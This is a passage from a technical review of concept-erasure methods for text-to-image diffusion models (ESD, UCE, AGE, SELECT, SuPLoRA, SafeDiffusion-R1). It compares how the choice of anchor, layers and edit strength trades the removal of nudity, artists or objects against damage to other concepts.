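With an empty anchor, removing "English springer" reduced that breed's recognition rate to zero. Rates for related breeds also fell sharply, while those for most other groups hardly changed. The exceptions were "bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "oboe", which got worse whichever concept the researchers removed. The original model had drawn these recognisably only about 60% of the time, so they may be fragile. Removing one concept could also hurt a second more than removing the second hurt the first. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the damage was also concentrated on related concepts, but the fragile ones included "projector" instead of "oboe".

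Next, Bui and colleagues removed the same concepts with seven different anchors each. A synonym did the least damage but also removed the least. Unrelated anchors did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Parent categories still damaged related concepts and removed the target slightly less well. In all five groups, a close relative preserved other concepts best, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck".

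Counting the top five guesses is lenient because the classifier already confuses these breeds. If the edited model drew a Clumber spaniel for "English setter", the classifier might still list the setter among its five guesses, and the test would count the setter as preserved. The stricter top-guess measure showed a similar but less pronounced pattern. The classifier's confidence scores also showed weak effects on more distant concepts.

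Zhang and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ten targets, including cats, ambulances and Mickey Mouse, changing only the anchor. They measured how much weaker the edited model's response to each concept was than the original model's.

| Type of anchor | Examples for "cat" | Fall for the target | Fall for near concepts | Fall for unrelated concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlaps the target | kitten, house cat | 4.2% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
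| Looks similar | tiger, lynx | 10.1% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| General or empty | animal, empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Sibling | wolf, rabbit, elephant | 15.5% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Far from the target | chair, airplane | 25.3% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The percentages are useful for comparing anchors but don't show whether a target is gone. In every row, removal damaged near concepts at least six times as much as unrelated ones, which agrees with Bui and colleagues. Sibling anchors did slightly better than general or empty ones on both removal and preservation. Far anchors did about twice as much damage but removed the most, so a developer who cares mainly about removal might still choose one. "Sibling" is a loose term here, since the siblings of "cat" include elephants and giraffes.

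### Choosing anchors and lists automatically

Nobody wants to pick an anchor by hand for hundreds of targets. Bui and colleagues' method, Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), searches for one during training. For target e, it looks for the anchor a that makes this sum as large as possible, while the weights θ′ change to make it small:

‖ε_θ′(e) − ε_θ(a)‖² + λ‖ε_θ′(a) − ε_θ(a)‖²

The first part is large when a concept's response differs from the target's, so maximizing it rules out synonyms. The second part is large for the concepts that the edit disturbs most, which tend to be closely related to the target. The same concept therefore serves as both the anchor and the retain set. In practice, the anchor is a mixture of a few words from the 100 nearest vocabulary entries. For nudity, the search selected words such as "model", "drawing" and "toy".

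In a test of removing five of ten easily recognised object classes, AGE kept the other five recognisable in 95.6% of images, compared with 56.1% for ESD and 97.6% for the original model. AGE also removed the targets better, with 95.7% of images free of them, compared with 88.9% for ESD.

These results depend on the vocabulary. When Bui and colleagues had ChatGPT propose the candidates, the replacements found for "church" were "chapel", "altar room" and "shrine". Only 41.8% of images were free of the targets with ChatGPT's lists, compared with 93.5% with a list of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Preservation was high with both.

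Removing all 25 NetFive concepts at once was harder. With the ImageNet list, AGE preserved 75 other concepts much better than ESD (91.8% against 72.1%), but it removed the targets less well (65.6% against 78.3%). One possible reason is that the concept most closely related to a target is often another target.

#### Sibling concepts

SELECT chooses the anchor before editing starts and passes it to an existing erasure method. A language model first proposes siblings of the target, which are concepts in the same parent category with different defining attributes. "Dachshund" is a sibling of "corgi", but "Welsh corgi" is not, because it is another name for the same breed.

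A second language model then scores how strongly each candidate calls up words associated with the target, because context can bring a removed concept back. After an edit that removes blood, for example, a prompt with "red", "wound" and "stain" may still produce bloodstains. SELECT discards candidates that share too many of these associations. It then swaps each remaining candidate into the original prompts and picks the one that gives the most natural sentences. The runners-up go into the retain set.

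Zhang and colleagues tested this on nine objects, using SPEED to make the edits. On average, a classifier still recognised the target in 45.9% of images with an empty anchor, 35.6% with the anchor "ground" and 0.5% with SELECT. Recognition of near concepts was 91–93% in all three cases. However, the retain sets also differed. SELECT's contained close relatives of the target, while the other two conditions used random objects such as pianos and toasters. "Ground" is also a poor stand-in for a parent category, so the result doesn't show that sibling anchors work better than parent anchors by this much.

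Their celebrity experiment is a cleaner comparison because every condition used the same retain set. With SPEED, replacing the anchor "a person" with a chosen sibling cut recognition of the removed celebrities from 24.2% to 12.7%, while recognition of the retained ones fell only from 89.3% to 88.7%. With MACE, recognition fell from 2.5% to 1.6% for the removed celebrities and from 79.0% to 76.9% for the retained ones, which is arguably a worse tradeoff.

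SELECT also builds each target's lists separately, and these can conflict. In the object tests, "cat" and "dog" were each other's anchors. Each anchor works alone, but a developer who applied both would get a model that swaps the two animals and removes neither. SELECT excludes candidates that conflict with another target, but fewer safe siblings remain as the number of related targets grows.

#### A graph of related concepts

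GrOCE, from Han and colleagues, concentrates on the target list. It builds a graph whose nodes are words in the text encoder's vocabulary and connects words with similar embeddings. Where many words crowd together, it demands a higher similarity before drawing a connection. To find what belongs with a target, it gives the target's node a score of one and lets the score spread along the connections:

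s = exp(−φL) Y

Y marks the target's node, L is a matrix that describes the connections, and φ sets how far the score spreads. GrOCE adds the eight highest-scoring words within two steps of the target to the target list. For "bear", these include "grizzly" and "panda". GrOCE then deletes words from the user's prompt if they are too strongly connected to this cluster.

When Han and colleagues used GrOCE to remove Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.63 to 16.92, lower than with any of the four methods they compared. Pictures of Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and Pikachu had an FID of 0 relative to the original model's, because GrOCE, like Semantic Surgery, doesn't change the model's weights, so a prompt that loses no words gives exactly the same picture as before.

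Leaving out the clustering lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy further, to 14.51, but raised the FID for other concepts to 426.74, which means their images were ruined. The choice of which words count as the target therefore almost entirely determined whether the removal was surgical or uselessly broad. Han and colleagues didn't test harmless concepts that fall inside a cluster. The graph relies on embedding similarity, so it could well place "cat" in the cluster for "dog".

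#### Parents and children

Removing many members of one category can also make the model worse at drawing the parent concept, because the members share features with it. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy*, show that the model gets worse at drawing "person" as a developer removes more celebrities. Their method, SuPLoRA, uses a language model to group the targets under parent concepts, so that jays and macaws go under "bird". It trains one small set of extra weights for each group while protecting that group's parent concept.

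For an input h, such as a word's embedding, an edited layer computes

output = W h + A B h

where W is the original matrix and the small matrices A and B hold the edit. SuPLoRA takes descriptions of the parent, finds the main directions of their embeddings, and chooses B so that B h = 0 along those directions. It then freezes B and trains only A. However A changes, the edit adds nothing to an input that lies entirely within the parent's directions. Real prompts only partly meet this condition, and the method later merges all the groups into one set of weights, so the protection is approximate.

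Tu and colleagues used SuPLoRA to remove 30 celebrities, 30 objects and four pornographic concepts together. Compared with MACE, SuPLoRA left fewer recognisable target objects (4.2% against 9.2%) but slightly more recognisable target celebrities (7.5% against 6.3%). It better preserved other celebrities (83.4% against 78.5%) and other objects (65.0% against 50.6%). Its CLIP score for parent concepts was 26.09, against 25.51 for MACE.

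The parent directions seem to explain little of the gain on parents. In a separate comparison, the parent score was 25.19 with ordinary training of both matrices, 26.08 with a random B frozen, and 26.21 with SuPLoRA. Limiting how much the edit can change accounted for most of the gain. Tu and colleagues note that the method may be less effective when the targets don't share a parent.

### Who should draw the boundary

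Most of these tools use software to build the lists. Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, build theirs from Wikipedia titles. They find the titles closest to the target, drop abstract or rarely viewed ones, and rank the rest by visual similarity. This saves labour and finds neighbours that a person might overlook. But it only identifies what resembles the target, and people can still disagree about whether a model should draw a Renaissance nude even if they agree that it resembles pornography.

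Xue and colleagues let domain experts correct the language model's lists, which is a sensible minimum. The developer has to make the final decision because it releases the weights, but it should consult people outside its own staff. An artist can identify the names and signature works closely tied to their style, but shouldn't be able to have sunflowers or dramatic lighting removed. For nudity, the developer should consult doctors and art teachers, who would notice if images they need were missing, and people who have been depicted in fake sexual images, who know what an overly narrow edit would still allow.

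Where these groups still disagree, the developer could limit the permanent edit to what nearly everyone wants removed and leave the disputed cases to filters, which each service can set for its own users. Users who download the model can delete those filters, so for the worst harms, such as sexual images of children, it is reasonable to make the permanent edit broader and accept the loss of some legitimate pictures. The developer should publish the target list, the anchors and the retain set, so that people who lose something they need can see why and argue for a change in the next release.

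## Fine-tuning: which layers to change and how strongly

Fine-tuning an image model means training it a little further, in this case until it stops drawing the target. The developer chooses which layers the training may change and how strongly to change them, and both choices affect how much else changes. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023, is a good method for studying these choices because it has two versions that change different layers and a single number that sets the strength. It is also still current because many later fine-tuning methods reuse its training objective, as Ziv and Sharif note in *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026).

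### Where ESD's training target comes from

Gandikota and colleagues begin with what the edited model should do, stated as probabilities. Write θ* for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, x for a picture and c for the target. They want

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

P_θ*(x) is how likely the original model is to draw x, and P_θ*(c | x) is how likely it is that x shows the target. Dividing by P_θ*(c | x) makes pictures of the target rarer, and η sets how much rarer. Suppose the original model is equally likely to draw two pictures, and that the first has a 0.9 probability of showing nudity and the second 0.01. With η = 1, the edited model should draw the second 90 times as often as the first, and with η = 2, 8,100 times as often. The formula has no cutoff, so a harmless picture of a swimmer with a 0.1 probability of showing nudity would also become ten times rarer relative to the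 second picture with η = 1.

A diffusion model doesn't output P(c | x), but Bayes' rule expresses it in terms of things the model does estimate:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) P(c) / P(x)

The next step is to substitute this into the first formula, take logarithms, and take the gradient with respect to x. P(c) and the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one don't depend on the picture, so they drop out:

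∇log P_θ(x) = ∇log P_θ*(x) − η [∇log P_θ*(x | c) − ∇log P_θ*(x)]

Each gradient points in the direction that would make the picture more probable. By a result called Tweedie's formula, the noise that the model predicts in a noisy picture is this gradient times a negative number that depends only on the noise level. That number is the same in every term, so it cancels. What remains is the training target:

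ε_θ(z_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η [ε_θ*(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)]

The right-hand side is the formula for classifier-free guidance with α = −η, so ESD trains the model to respond to "nudity" as the original model would if it were guided away from nudity. To check what the term in brackets contains, Gandikota and colleagues amplified it tenfold and decoded it into a picture, which showed the target's style and attributes.

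The last step of the derivation is looser than the others. The first formula describes all the images the model generates, but the training target applies only to the prompt c. Training also changes the outputs for other prompts because the model uses the same weights for them, and the formula doesn't control how much they change.

Guidance also amplifies the edit during image generation. If training reached the target exactly and left the empty-prompt prediction unchanged, the usual guidance of α = 7.5 would push the prediction for a "nudity" prompt away from nudity by 7.5η times the bracketed term, or 75 times at η = 10. Training only approximates these conditions, but the amplification may help explain why large values of η can be destructive.

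### One training step

Gandikota and colleagues keep two copies of the model, one frozen and one that they train. A single step for the target "nudity" goes like this:

1. The copy in training starts from random noise and, with the prompt "nudity", denoises it part of the way, which gives z_t.
2. The frozen copy predicts the noise in z_t twice, once with the prompt and once without.
3. The program combines these two predictions into the target above.
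4. The copy in training predicts the noise in z_t with the prompt, and the program adjusts its weights to reduce the squared difference from the target.

Training repeats this 1,000 times, with one sample per step. The method needs only the name of the target, not photographs, because the model generates its own training examples. Training includes no harmless prompts, so it cannot detect damage to the images the model generates from them.

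Real images can replace the generated ones if the target is a single picture. Using Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* in this way stopped the model from reproducing the painting, but the model could still imitate Van Gogh's style. Removing many artworks at once distorted other famous artworks that the model had memorised but hardly changed pictures that weren't art.

### Cross-attention or everything else

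The two versions of ESD use the same training target but train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, so it suppresses a concept mainly when the prompt names it. ESD-u trains the U-Net's other layers, which help generate the concept whether or not the prompt mentions it, so its effect is broader.

After ESD-x erases Van Gogh's style, prompts with his name no longer produce it, and pictures in other artists' styles look almost the same as before. ESD-u also erases his style, but it strips features that other artists' styles share with his, such as brushwork, from pictures in those styles, because it changes the layers that draw these features. Gandikota and colleagues therefore recommend ESD-x for styles and ESD-u for nudity and objects.

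"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" reports a test of ESD-x on five contemporary artists and styles. Thirteen participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. The unedited model's imitations averaged 3.21, about the same as real works by similar artists (3.16). ESD-x reduced this to 1.12. It also affected imitations of artists who were not the target, which averaged 2.92, but less than the two sampling methods in the study did (2.50 and 2.44). The sample is small, but the effect on the targets is too large to be due to chance.

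However, ESD-x also affects phrases related to the target. The researchers used it to remove paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", and then prompted for the "Eiffel Tower". The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. The text encoder gives related phrases similar embeddings, so changing the model's response to one phrase partly changes its response to others. This helps when a developer has missed a synonym, but it can also damage related concepts that should be kept.

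ESD-x's reliance on words is a serious weakness for nudity. On I2P's sexual prompts, most of which don't ask for nudity outright, classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images. At η = 3, ESD-x reduced this to 23% and ESD-u to 12%. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar pattern. NudeNet detected 646 exposed body parts in the original model's I2P images, 312 after ESD-x and 121 after ESD-u.

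*Unified Concept Editing*, whose first author, Gandikota, also led the work on ESD, mistakenly states in one passage that ESD-u freezes everything except cross-attention, which is true of ESD-x. A later passage describes ESD-u correctly, and the paper's object results for ESD-u match the original ones, so the mistake seems to be only in the wording.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that the cross-attention keys and values make up only 2.23% of the U-Net's weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their method also edits self-attention to reach more of the network.

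#### Depth within the network

The effect of an edit also depends on which cross-attention layers the developer changes. The U-Net's shallow (outer) layers process the latent at high resolution, and its deep layers process it at low resolution. *HOSE* (2026) reports that changes to shallow layers mainly affect the picture's structure, while changes to deep layers account for most of the removal of harmful content. Its method therefore allows larger changes to deep layers and only small ones to shallow layers, where it reduces the changes until visible faults disappear.

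The results in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) partly support this. In a test that removed 100 celebrities one after another, editing only the low-resolution layers worked, as did editing all layers, but editing only the high-resolution or only the middle layers failed. Unlike in *HOSE*, editing every layer preserved other content about as well as editing only the low-resolution ones. The two methods calculate their edits differently, and a general preservation score might miss a misplaced limb, so it isn't clear how much protection the shallow layers need.

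#### Newer models

The choice between ESD-x and ESD-u doesn't carry over directly to FLUX, which has no separate cross-attention layers to train or leave alone (*EraseAnything++*, 2026). *GEM* trained the query and key matrices in FLUX's joint attention blocks instead, but acknowledges that the right choice of weights for ESD on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 is less established.

ESD can still work there. Ziv and Sharif tuned η and the learning rate for each model, then tested on 1,000 prompts more explicit than those in I2P. The share of images flagged by NudeNet fell from 25.6% to 5.7% on FLUX Dev and from 24.3% to 8.2% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Scores from HPSv2, a model trained on people's preferences between images, barely changed on harmless prompts. But the removal is less complete than these figures suggest. Stable Diffusion's original safety filter still flagged 32.5% of the edited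 FLUX Dev's images, down from 61.1%. When the edited Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated five images per prompt, NudeNet flagged at least one for 26.5% of prompts.

ESD did worse on models that developers had retrained to generate an image in about four steps instead of dozens. On the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, NudeNet still flagged 15.0% of images after ESD. Ziv and Sharif give two likely reasons. Some fast models are more sensitive to small weight changes. Their training also builds guidance into the prompted prediction, which distorts the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions that ESD relies on.

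### How strongly to push

To measure the effect of η, Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity with ESD-u at three strengths. They then generated 1,000 images for each of ten ordinary object classes and checked how often an image classifier recognised the right object. The last column is the added damage divided by the added removal.

| η | Nudity removed | Cut in object accuracy | Extra damage per extra point of removal |
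| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 0.08 |
| 3 | 88% | 14% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | 5.0 |

The first 83 points of removal do very little damage. Going from η = 1 to 3 adds 5 points of removal and 7 points of damage, and going from 3 to 10 adds 4 points of removal and 20 points of damage. Each extra point of removal therefore does about 3.6 times as much damage in the second increase as in the first. The researchers don't say whether the cuts in accuracy are percentage points or relative to the original accuracy, but the ratio is the same either way. These numbers are rough, since there are only three settings.

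The amount of nudity that remains gives some reason to use the higher settings. The original model produced 796 images with exposed body parts on I2P, so these percentages leave about 135, 96 and 64. Each increase in η removes roughly a third of the remaining images. A developer trying to prevent a very serious harm might accept a lot of damage to other images for that reduction. For ordinary adult nudity, η = 10 seems hard to justify, since it ruins many pictures of things like churches and golf balls and still leaves 64 images with exposed body parts.

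A larger η also affects other kinds of content. Classifiers flagged 43% of the original model's images for I2P's violence prompts. After fine-tuning on only the prompt "nudity", they flagged 37% at η = 1 and 26% at η = 10. A developer may welcome this side effect, but it means the edit reaches well beyond nudity.

The 83% figure also depends on how one counts. In *Unified Concept Editing*, the reduction for ESD-u on the same I2P prompts is 64%.

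### The same strength on ten objects

Even with η fixed, results vary a lot between targets. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models at η = 1, each with one object class removed. They generated 500 images per class from every model and measured how often a classifier's top prediction was correct.

| Class removed | Accuracy on that class | Accuracy on the other nine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Church | 73.8% → 54.2% | 78.7% → 71.6% |
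| Golf ball | 97.4% → 5.8% | 76.1% → 65.6% |
| French horn | 99.6% → 0.4% | 75.8% → 49.4% |
| Average of all ten | 78.2% → 12.6% | 78.2% → 63.2% |

Removing a class can leave too much of it behind or damage other classes. For "church", the edit mostly removed crosses and left the building, so the classifier still recognised a church more than half the time. Parachutes similarly lost their ribs but often remained parachutes. Removing "French horn" worked almost perfectly, but it visibly distorted other objects and lowered accuracy on the other nine classes by 26 points.

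Removing "golf ball" did less than half as much damage to the other classes as removing "French horn", even though it disappeared almost as completely, so thorough removal doesn't always cause heavy damage. Removing "cassette player", which the original model drew recognisably only 15.6% of the time, lowered the others' scores by 20.6 points. A developer therefore can't predict the damage from how well the model draws the target or from how much of it the edit removes, and should tune the strength separately for each target.

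The 15-point average loss is also worrying because most of the other nine classes, which include a fish, a dog, a petrol pump and a chain saw, are nothing like the target. Training layers used for every prompt, with no retain set, evidently damages unrelated concepts as well as similar ones. Closed-form edits, which calculate the new weights from a formula, later did better on these same classes.

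### Why FID missed the damage

At η = 1, removing nudity improved FID on everyday captions even though it lowered object accuracy. A wrong object has little effect on FID if the images as a whole look realistic, and a model that draws less nudity may match COCO's photographs better even if it draws objects such as chain saws less accurately. At η = 3, the damage was large enough that FID worsened from the original model's 14.50 to 17.27.

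*Unified Concept Editing* shows this more clearly because it compares the edited pictures with both real photographs and the original model's pictures. ESD-u changed the pictures considerably, even though its FID against the photographs was slightly better than the original model's (14.16 against 14.49). Its pictures had an LPIPS distance of 0.23 from the original model's, compared with 0.18 for ESD-x.

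Other researchers haven't reproduced the improvement. *All but One* (Hong, Lee and Woo, 2023) reports that FID rose from 13.59 to 14.27 when ESD removed nudity, and *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a rise from 13.20 to 15.73. Sample size alone can change the score far more than these edits did. In *Differential Vector Erasure*, the same unedited model scores 115.27 with 480 captions and 21.32 with 10,000. A one-point change in either direction after an edit is therefore poor evidence of how the edit affected any particular subject.

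### Holding the layout still

Hong and colleagues wanted the edited model to produce nearly the same picture from the same seed and prompt, but without the target. They found that ESD often changed a picture's layout completely and sometimes gave unrecognisable results for short prompts.

Their explanation is that guidance uses the empty-prompt prediction for every prompt, so if training shifts it, every picture changes. ESD has nothing to prevent this. *All but One* trains only the prompt's effect and adds a penalty for shifting the rest:

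‖γ [ε_θ(z, c) − sg(ε_θ(z))] − γ [ε_θ*(z, c′) − ε_θ*(z)]‖² + λ ‖ε_θ(z) − ε_θ*(z)‖²

Here c′ is the replacement concept and γ is the guidance strength. The first part makes the target's effect resemble the replacement's. The sg means that ε_θ(z) is held fixed there, so training can't reduce the error by changing the empty-prompt prediction. The second part keeps that prediction close to the original, and λ sets how closely.

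For nudity, the method steers away from "sexual" and towards "bikini" and "pants". It uses only the largest 5% of values in each direction, on the theory that these carry the core of the concept and the rest carries unwanted associations. The paper gives the example of replacing "bubble gun" with "gun", where the developer wants the object but not the war and violence associated with the word.

Hong and colleagues also trained a different set of layers from ESD. They trained the output layer of each attention block, in both cross-attention and self-attention, and left unchanged the queries and keys, which determine what each part of the picture attends to. This kept the layout more stable than training the cross-attention layers did. They trained for 200 steps, compared with ESD's 1,000.

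To measure changes in layout, they generated 1,000 random objects from the same seeds before and after the edit and compared the pictures with SSIM, a structural similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Their method scored 0.762 and ESD scored 0.231. But their method only reduced the average NudeNet nudity score from 0.69 to 0.33, compared with 0.04 for ESD. Their edit is surgical in that it spares other pictures, but it doesn't remove nudity adequately, since almost half of the original nudity score remains.

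This follows partly from the design. A larger λ preserved the layout better but weakened the removal, and a large enough λ overwhelmed the removal. The method also handled painting styles badly, either weakening most of them about equally or barely removing the target, depending on the strength of the constraint.

SSIM arguably makes ESD look worse than it is, because a user who asks for a dog and gets a good picture of a different dog hasn't lost anything. Hong and colleagues count any unintended change from the original model's picture as a fault. This standard is sensible for detecting side effects, but a developer who cares mainly about safety doesn't need to meet it.

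### Rewarding safe pictures

*SafeDiffusion-R1*, published in May 2026, replaces ESD's fixed target with reinforcement learning. The model generates several images for the same prompt, a second model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training changes small matrices added to all the attention layers. These matrices have about 2.4 million weights, compared with 860 million in the U-Net.

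The score comes from a version of CLIP trained on human preferences. Before training, Kumar and colleagues average the embeddings of some safe phrases, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and of some explicit ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, is a safety direction v. If a prompt's embedding z_T points away from v, the program scores each picture against a shifted version of the prompt:

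r = z_I · z_T′, where z_T′ = (z_T + βv) / ‖z_T + βv‖

Here z_I is the picture's embedding, and β = 0.5 sets the size of the shift. The image model still receives the original, explicit prompt. Its score is high when the picture fits a safer version of the request, so the program effectively sets a different anchor for each prompt.

Each picture's score, r, then becomes an advantage, (r − mean) / standard deviation, using the mean and standard deviation of the scores for that prompt's pictures. Kumar and colleagues argue that without this step the explicit prompts would dominate training and cause overcorrection, because their scores differ so much from those of ordinary prompts. A further penalty helps keep the model from drifting too far. The training prompts included about 1,900 on nudity and over 7,100 harmless ones that asked for specific objects, colours and positions.

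In the strictest setting, the reward penalises unsafe pictures without using the safe phrases. That setting cut NudeNet's detections on I2P from 646 to 15, compared with 31 for the ordinary setting. The picture changes when one separates the body parts and looks at Q16, a classifier that flags many kinds of inappropriate image:

| Measure on I2P | Original | ESD-u | Ordinary setting | Strictest setting |
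| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All detections | 646 | 121 | 31 | 15 |
| Breasts, genitals and buttocks | 304 | 33 | 4 | 3 |
| Feet, bellies and armpits | 342 | 88 | 27 | 12 |
| Inappropriate images, all prompts | 48.9% | 32.8% | 18.1% | 33.4% |
| Inappropriate images, sexual prompts | 60.2% | 35.0% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the overly restrictive reward made the model generalise less well to other kinds of unsafe content. The ordinary setting reduced violence, self-harm and shocking images as well as nudity, although its unsafe training prompts were all about nudity. The strictest setting lost much of this benefit, and on harassment prompts it did slightly worse than the original model (39.6% against 37.5%).

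The strictest setting brought little benefit in return. It cut total detections from 31 to 15, but almost all of that drop came from feet, bellies and armpits, and the count for more explicit body parts only went from 4 to 3. On the sexual prompts, Q16 flagged more than twice as many images in the strictest setting as in the ordinary one, so a developer who chose between the two by total detections would pick the worse model.

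Results on harmless pictures are mixed. On GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, the ordinary setting improved the score from 42.1% to 47.8%. Some of that gain comes from training on similar prompts, since a version trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.1%. FID on everyday captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, compared with 40.73 for ESD. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on the model's own pictures, which is plausible, but they don't test it.

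Their other experiments show how easily the reward can go wrong. When they used a longer and more varied list of safe phrases written by ChatGPT, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%. They also trained only on explicit prompts, with a reward that penalised any match between the picture and the prompt. The average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.91 to 167.49, and the model produced blurred, structureless images that matched no prompt.

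## Closed-form edits: changing one concept while holding others fixed

ESD trains for 1,000 steps, and its objective has no term that keeps other concepts unchanged. A closed-form edit computes the new weights from a formula, which can include a list of concepts to protect. This works because the cross-attention matrices W_k and W_v simply multiply a word's embedding. Finding a matrix that gives some embeddings new outputs and keeps the outputs of others the same is a least-squares problem, like fitting a straight line to a set of points, and it has an exact solution.

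### From TIME to UCE

The formula comes from TIME, a method that wasn't designed to remove anything. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted to change what a model assumes when the prompt leaves something open, for example that roses are red. TIME takes a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses". In the destination prompt the embedding of "roses" also carries information about "blue". TIME then looks for the matrix W that minimises

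Σ_i ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + λ ‖W − W_old‖²

Here c_i is the embedding of a word in the source prompt, and v_i* is the output that the old matrix W_old gave for the same word in the destination prompt. The sum is small when the edited matrix treats plain roses as the old one treated blue roses. The λ term penalises any change to the matrix, whichever concepts the change affects. Setting the derivative to zero gives

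W = (Σ_i v_i* c_iᵀ + λ W_old) (Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ + λ I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The program does this once for each key and value matrix in the model's 16 cross-attention layers, which takes about 0.4 seconds. To remove a concept with the same formula, one only has to choose a different v*.

Orgad and colleagues tested 104 edits, such as turning "a dog" into "a green dog". By CLIP classification, the edits took effect in 88.1% of pictures for the edited prompts and 69.0% for related prompts such as "a puppy". But they also spread to prompts that should have stayed the same, such as "a cat", where the share of correct pictures fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. FID didn't reflect this damage either, and improved slightly from 12.67 to 12.10. Raising λ reduces the unwanted spread to cats, but also the intended spread to puppies, because the penalty doesn't distinguish between them.

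Edits also interfered with one another. When the researchers edited "software developer" to make the model draw more women in that role, the model also drew more women as CEOs. They measured gender imbalance on a scale from 0 (equal numbers) to 1 (all one gender). Editing 35 professions one at a time reduced the average from 0.57 to 0.28, but editing them all together with a single λ reduced it only to 0.48.

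Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from Gandikota and colleagues, addresses this by adding a retain set. With E as the list of concepts to edit and P as the list to preserve, it minimises

Σ_{i∈E} ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_{j∈P} ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

and the solution is

W = (Σ_{i∈E} v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_{i∈E} c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_{j∈P} c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The sum over E penalizes the distance between each target's output and its intended new output, v*, while the sum over P penalizes any change in a retained concept's output. For an artist's style, v* is the old output for a word like "art", and for nudity it is the old output for an empty prompt.

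The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the embedding space. To guarantee this, UCE also retains one artificial vector along each coordinate axis. These vectors have the same effect as TIME's λ penalty, so UCE with an empty retain set is identical to TIME. Adding concepts to the retain set protects them beyond what the penalty provides.

UCE did well on the ten object classes on which ESD had done poorly, even with no retain set. A classifier still recognised the removed class in 2.6% of pictures on average, against 12.6% for ESD-u, and it recognised the other nine classes in 79.8%, against 63.2% for ESD-u and 78.2% for the original model. On nudity, UCE did about as well as ESD-x, which also edits only cross-attention. It reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P by 49%, against 64% for ESD-u, but changed everyday pictures about half as much, with an LPIPS distance of 0.12 against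 0.23.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Word embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 dimensions, but two are enough to show how the terms conflict. Let the old matrix be the identity, so that each concept's output equals its embedding. The target is "cat" at (1, 0), and the edit should change its output to (0, 0), with λ = 0.1. The outputs for three other animals should not change: "tiger" at (0.8, 0.6), "lion" at (0.6, 0.8) and "rabbit" at (0.8, −0.6). These positions are invented, and chosen so that the tiger and the rabbit are equally similar to the cat but lie on opposite sides of it.

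With no retain set, the formula gives a matrix with rows (0.09, 0) and (0, 1), which shrinks the first coordinate to about a tenth of its value and leaves the second unchanged. The cat's first coordinate ends up at 0.09 instead of zero because the penalty limits the change. The first coordinates of the tiger and the rabbit each fall by 0.73.

Adding the tiger to the retain set adds its term to the matrix to invert, which then has rows (1.74, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.46). The edited matrix becomes one with rows (0.19, 0.84) and (0, 1). Its new entry adds 0.84 times the second coordinate to the first. The tiger regains most of what it lost because its second coordinate is positive, while the rabbit loses even more because its second coordinate is negative.

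| Concept | No retain set | Tiger retained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat: what remains | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Tiger: shift | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Lion: shift | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Rabbit: shift | 0.73 | 1.15 |

Protecting the tiger made the removal less complete and increased the damage to the rabbit by more than half. Protecting listed concepts can therefore increase the damage to unlisted ones. It doesn't always, since the lion was also unlisted and benefited from resembling the tiger.

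The example exaggerates how much protecting one concept harms others. In two dimensions, protecting the tiger leaves the edit only one other direction to use. In 768 dimensions, one retained concept takes up little of the space, and an unlisted concept suffers noticeably only if it leans away from the retained one in the same way the rabbit does. The limited evidence for UCE looks more like the lion's case. When Gandikota and colleagues removed ten artists and varied the number they retained, 100 artists on neither list were almost unchanged once the retain set had at least 500 names. But that experiment tested only whether retaining some artists protects others, not what happens to faces or flowers. And with hundreds of retained concepts plus hundreds of targets, the spare directions start to run out, so the real model becomes more like the two-dimensional one.

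### Why many small edits become a broad one

To find UCE's limits, Gandikota and colleagues removed some of a set of 1,000 artists from the model and retained the rest. They scored the edited models on COCO captions of everyday scenes.

| Artists removed | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS from original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 | 0.13 |
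| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
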